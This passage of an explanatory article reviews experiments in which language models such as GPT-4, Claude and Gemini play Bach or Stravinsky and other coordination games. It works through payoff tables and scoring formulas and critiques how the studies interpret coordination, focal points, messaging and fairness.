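
Akata and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 predict the partner's choice first and then make its own. With this prompt, it began to alternate in round 5. We can work out the points from the payoffs:

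| GPT-4's play as player 1 | Rounds matched | GPT-4's points | Partner's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt: always its favourite | 5 | 50 | 35 |
| Predicting first: alternates from round 5 | 8 | 71 | 65 |
| Alternating from round 1 (not observed) | 10 | 85 | 85 |

Insisting can pay if the partner might give in, but this partner never would, so GPT-4's stubbornness cost it points as well.

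The new prompt did not help in every pairing. As player 2, GPT-4 matched the turn-taking partner in only 30 per cent of rounds when it predicted first, down from 50 per cent with the ordinary prompt. Two copies that both predicted first matched in every round, but always on player 1's favourite, which gave player 1 100 points and player 2 70. The prompt also made GPT-4 easier to exploit. As player 2, GPT-4 never gave in to a partner that always chose player 1's favourite when it had the ordinary prompt, but it gave in every time when it predicted first. Both players gained from this, but the partner gained more. All these rates are multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests that each pairing played only one ten-round game, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

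An experiment with 195 people provides better evidence. Each played ten rounds of Bach or Stravinsky and ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers told them that their partner could be a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. In Bach or Stravinsky, people coordinated more often with the version of GPT-4 that predicted their move before choosing its own, and they scored about 0.74 points more on average. Their scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not differ significantly between the two versions. People were also more likely to think the version that predicted first was human.

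### Twenty-five newer models

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Two of the games were versions of Bach or Stravinsky with the same payoffs of 10 and 7. The second version swapped which option favoured which player, so that a model's tendency to choose one option would not be mistaken for a preference for the outcome that paid it more.

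Affonso reports that the models' coordination rates, the share of rounds in which the players matched, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. But these rates pool six games: the two versions of Bach or Stravinsky, two versions of the Stag Hunt, a focal-point game and Matching Pennies. The paper's text and tables give no separate rate for Bach or Stravinsky, although the public dataset records each game.

Pooling the games makes the rates hard to interpret. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so two perfect players match half the time. Suppose a model also matched in half its rounds of Bach or Stravinsky, as GPT-4 did with the turn-taking partner, and in every round of the other three games. If the six games counted equally, its pooled rate would be 0.75, near the middle of the reported range.

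Sixteen mostly cheaper models played one another and copies of themselves, with five trials for each pairing and game. The nine frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had easier partners. They played only fixed strategies, with one trial for each condition. In the coordination games, these strategies included always choosing one option, always choosing the other, and alternating. A model that always chose its preferred option would match these three strategies in all, none and half of the rounds, which averages to half. A model that quickly learned to follow its partner would match them much more often. These trials can therefore show whether a frontier model adapts to a predictable partner, but not what happens when two frontier models prefer different options.

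Affonso found much larger differences in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. But the more cooperative models did not demand less in a negotiation game where two models each demanded a share of a fixed sum.

### Two copies of one model

If two companies buy the same model, their agents may reason in nearly the same way. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this similarity helps. They ran two independent copies of a model and told each that its counterpart was the same model. The copies played one round without exchanging messages. Each gave a probability for every action, and the researchers used these probabilities to calculate the pair's expected total payoff.

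They turned this total into a score from −1 to 1. If a is the total the copies achieve, N the total in the worst symmetric equilibrium, O the best possible total and W the worst, the score is

(a − N)/(O − N) when a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) when a is below N.

In the symmetric game, which Sinishaw and colleagues use as their example, N is 2.4, O is 5 and W is 0:

| What the two copies do | Chance of a match | Total payoff | Score |
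|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Bach | 100% | 5 | 1.00 |
| Each insists with probability 1/2 | 50% | 2.5 | 0.04 |
| Each insists with probability 3/5 (the mixed equilibrium) | 48% | 2.4 | 0.00 |
| Both always insist, or both always concede | 0% | 0 | −1.00 |

Sinishaw and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in Bach or Stravinsky, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. With the payoffs in the table, a score in that range would mean the copies matched roughly 72 to 80 per cent of the time. Gemma 4 e4B, a small model from Google, scored −0.88, which would mean a match only about 6 per cent of the time. These conversions are approximate because the scores average over games with two to five actions.

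Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the negative scores to the agents' identical reasoning, which they say leaves the agents no way to choose the "different actions or roles" that the best joint play requires. The part about actions is wrong for this game, because the payoff table shows that the copies do best when they choose the *same* concert. They need different actions in the researchers' anti-coordination game, where both players gain by choosing differently.

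The part about roles is right, because one copy has to insist and the other has to concede. The effect of identical reasoning therefore depends on which rule both copies follow. They match every time if both choose the option listed first, but never if both choose their own favourite or both choose the other's favourite. Either of those last two rules would score −1, so Gemma's result doesn't show that it was selfish.

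The second row of the table gives an upper limit for copies that act independently. If both insist with the same probability p, they match with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. Knowing that they are identical can therefore raise their score only to 0.04. To score much higher, they need something that both see in the same way, such as a label or the order of the options. They could also use their positions in the game. Sinishaw and colleagues say they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. If the prompts included those names, both copies could have followed the rule "go to Player 1's favourite".

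The same limit helps explain results from Cobben and colleagues, whose *GT-HarmBench* includes 141 Battle of the Sexes scenarios. The same model decides for both sides, and a pair succeeds whenever it matches, because both matches give the highest total. Here are the success rates for some of the 15 models, next to their rates in pure coordination:

| Model | Pure coordination | Battle of the Sexes |
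|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 91% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | 57% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 40% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 85% | 23% |
| Average of all 15 | 80% | 47% |

When the two sides prefer different outcomes, the average coordination rate falls to about what coin tosses would produce. Claude 4.5 Opus's 68 per cent is too high for copies that behave alike in both roles, so something in the scenarios probably made one option stand out to both. GPT-5 Nano's 23 per cent is about what would result if each copy insisted on its preferred outcome 87 per cent of the time, or conceded that often.

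Whether the partner is a copy may not matter much. Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, studied more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. They found that cooperation depended on whether a model inferred that its partner's choices were correlated with its own. A stranger with correlated choices elicited as much cooperation as a correlated copy did. That belief is a good reason to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in Bach or Stravinsky a model also has to know whether "the same choice" means that both players pick the same concert or that both insist on their own favourite.

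### Labels and focal points

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether models find the same options salient. They gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Both players win if they choose the same answer, so the questions involve no conflict of interest.

When the task was to coordinate, the seven open models in the main comparison did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often used cultural associations, while the models relied more on cues such as an option's position in the middle of a range. When asked to choose the most culturally relevant option, the models matched or beat people on both sets.

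More reasoning did not help. When GPT-oss-120B reasoned at greater length, it often produced elaborate arguments and then chose the first option in a list that the researchers had shuffled. Two copies can coordinate that way only if they see the list in the same order. Models from the same family coordinated much better with each other because their answers were less varied. Two companies might therefore get some coordination simply by choosing the same supplier.

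These results may not carry over to Bach or Stravinsky, since labels helped people much less in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiment when the players' interests conflicted. Aharon and colleagues also show that there may be no unique focal point if the players find different options salient, as they do if each player's own favourite stands out most to that player.

Aharon and colleagues tested one game with conflicting interests, the *Bargaining Table*. Two players have a 9-by-9 board with valuable disks on it, and each separately assigns every disk to itself or to the other player. If they agree about a disk, the chosen player gets its full value. If they disagree, each loses 20 per cent of that value. With a single disk worth 10, the payoffs are (10, 0) or (0, 10) if the players agree and (−2, −2) if they disagree. Each disk is a harsher version of Bach or Stravinsky, because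 the player who gives way gets nothing.

The researchers paired two GPT-oss models with recorded human choices from an earlier study. The larger model behaved much like a simple strategy that gives each disk to the nearer player. It earned 28.5 points on average, and its human partners earned 32.0. The smaller model earned about the same, but its partners earned only 18.8. When told to be greedy, the larger model earned 27.3 points and its partners earned 31.5, both slightly less than before.

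This result is more encouraging than those from the matrix game, but the board also makes coordination easier. For most disks, one player is closer than the other, and both can see which one. Players in Bach or Stravinsky have no such cue unless they can agree on what a label or a player number means. With several disks, each player can also win some and lose others in the same round, much as players who take turns do over many rounds.

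### Messages and language

Models that can't find a shared cue could discuss the problem instead. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had pairs of GPT-4o agents and pairs of Llama 4 Maverick agents play with the same payoffs of 10 and 7, for one round or ten. In half the games, each agent sent one message before every choice. They ran the experiment in English, Arabic and Vietnamese, and gave each agent either a cooperative or a selfish personality.

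Messages often failed to help the agents coordinate. In the repeated games without messages, GPT-4o agents mismatched almost every time at first and gradually reached moderate coordination. With messages, they improved only slightly and coordinated less overall. Llama 4 Maverick agents also improved modestly over ten rounds without messages, but got slightly worse with them.

In Vietnamese, the Llama agents earned as much or more when they could send messages, but in English and Arabic they often did slightly better without messages, especially in one-round games. Pairs that included selfish agents tended to earn less. However, Buscemi and colleagues ran each combination of conditions only ten times, and their confidence intervals are wide, so the differences between languages may not be reliable.

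The agents' messages were long enough to contain a proposal. In the English repeated games, Llama's messages averaged more than 660 characters and GPT-4o's more than 500. Much simpler messages helped the people in Cooper and colleagues' experiment, though they helped most when only one player could send them. Buscemi and colleagues did not test that arrangement.

The sender also has to keep to the plan after reading the other agent's message. If each agent proposes its own favourite and then switches to the other's, they still mismatch. Longer or friendlier messages don't solve this unless the agents also know whose proposal takes priority. Akata and colleagues' prompt has a similar weakness, because both agents may give way if each predicts that the other will insist.

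### Equal totals and fairness

Akata, Affonso and Buscemi use payoffs that add up to 17 across the two players, whichever option they match on. The totals for the two matches are also equal in Sinishaw and colleagues' example. Like *GT-HarmBench*, these experiments therefore measure coordination and, in the repeated games, turn-taking, but not disagreement over fairness.

In one check, Akata and colleagues gradually shifted the payoffs so that the option that favored GPT-4 changed from one to the other. GPT-4 never alternated between the options, but repeatedly chose whichever one favored it. That looks more like self-interest than a principle, although the check was not designed to separate the two.

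A model's choices in both roles of the asymmetric game would be more informative:

| As player 1 | As player 2 | Consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | Bach | Maximising the total |
| Stravinsky | Stravinsky | Equalising the payoffs |
| Bach | Stravinsky | Insisting on its own favourite |
| Stravinsky | Bach | Giving way to the other player |

Researchers would also have to swap the labels, as Affonso did, because a model that always picks the first-listed option would otherwise appear to follow a principle. They would also need to find out which choice the model predicts its partner will make, because even a selfish player 1 will choose Stravinsky if it is sure its partner will, and earn 2 instead of nothing.

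The scoring would have to change for such a game, because Sinishaw and colleagues' formula gives full marks only for the highest total payoff. In the asymmetric game, the total is 2 at the mixed equilibrium, 4 at Stravinsky and 5 at Bach. A pair that always chose Stravinsky, the equal split, would therefore score (4 − 2)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67, despite coordinating perfectly.
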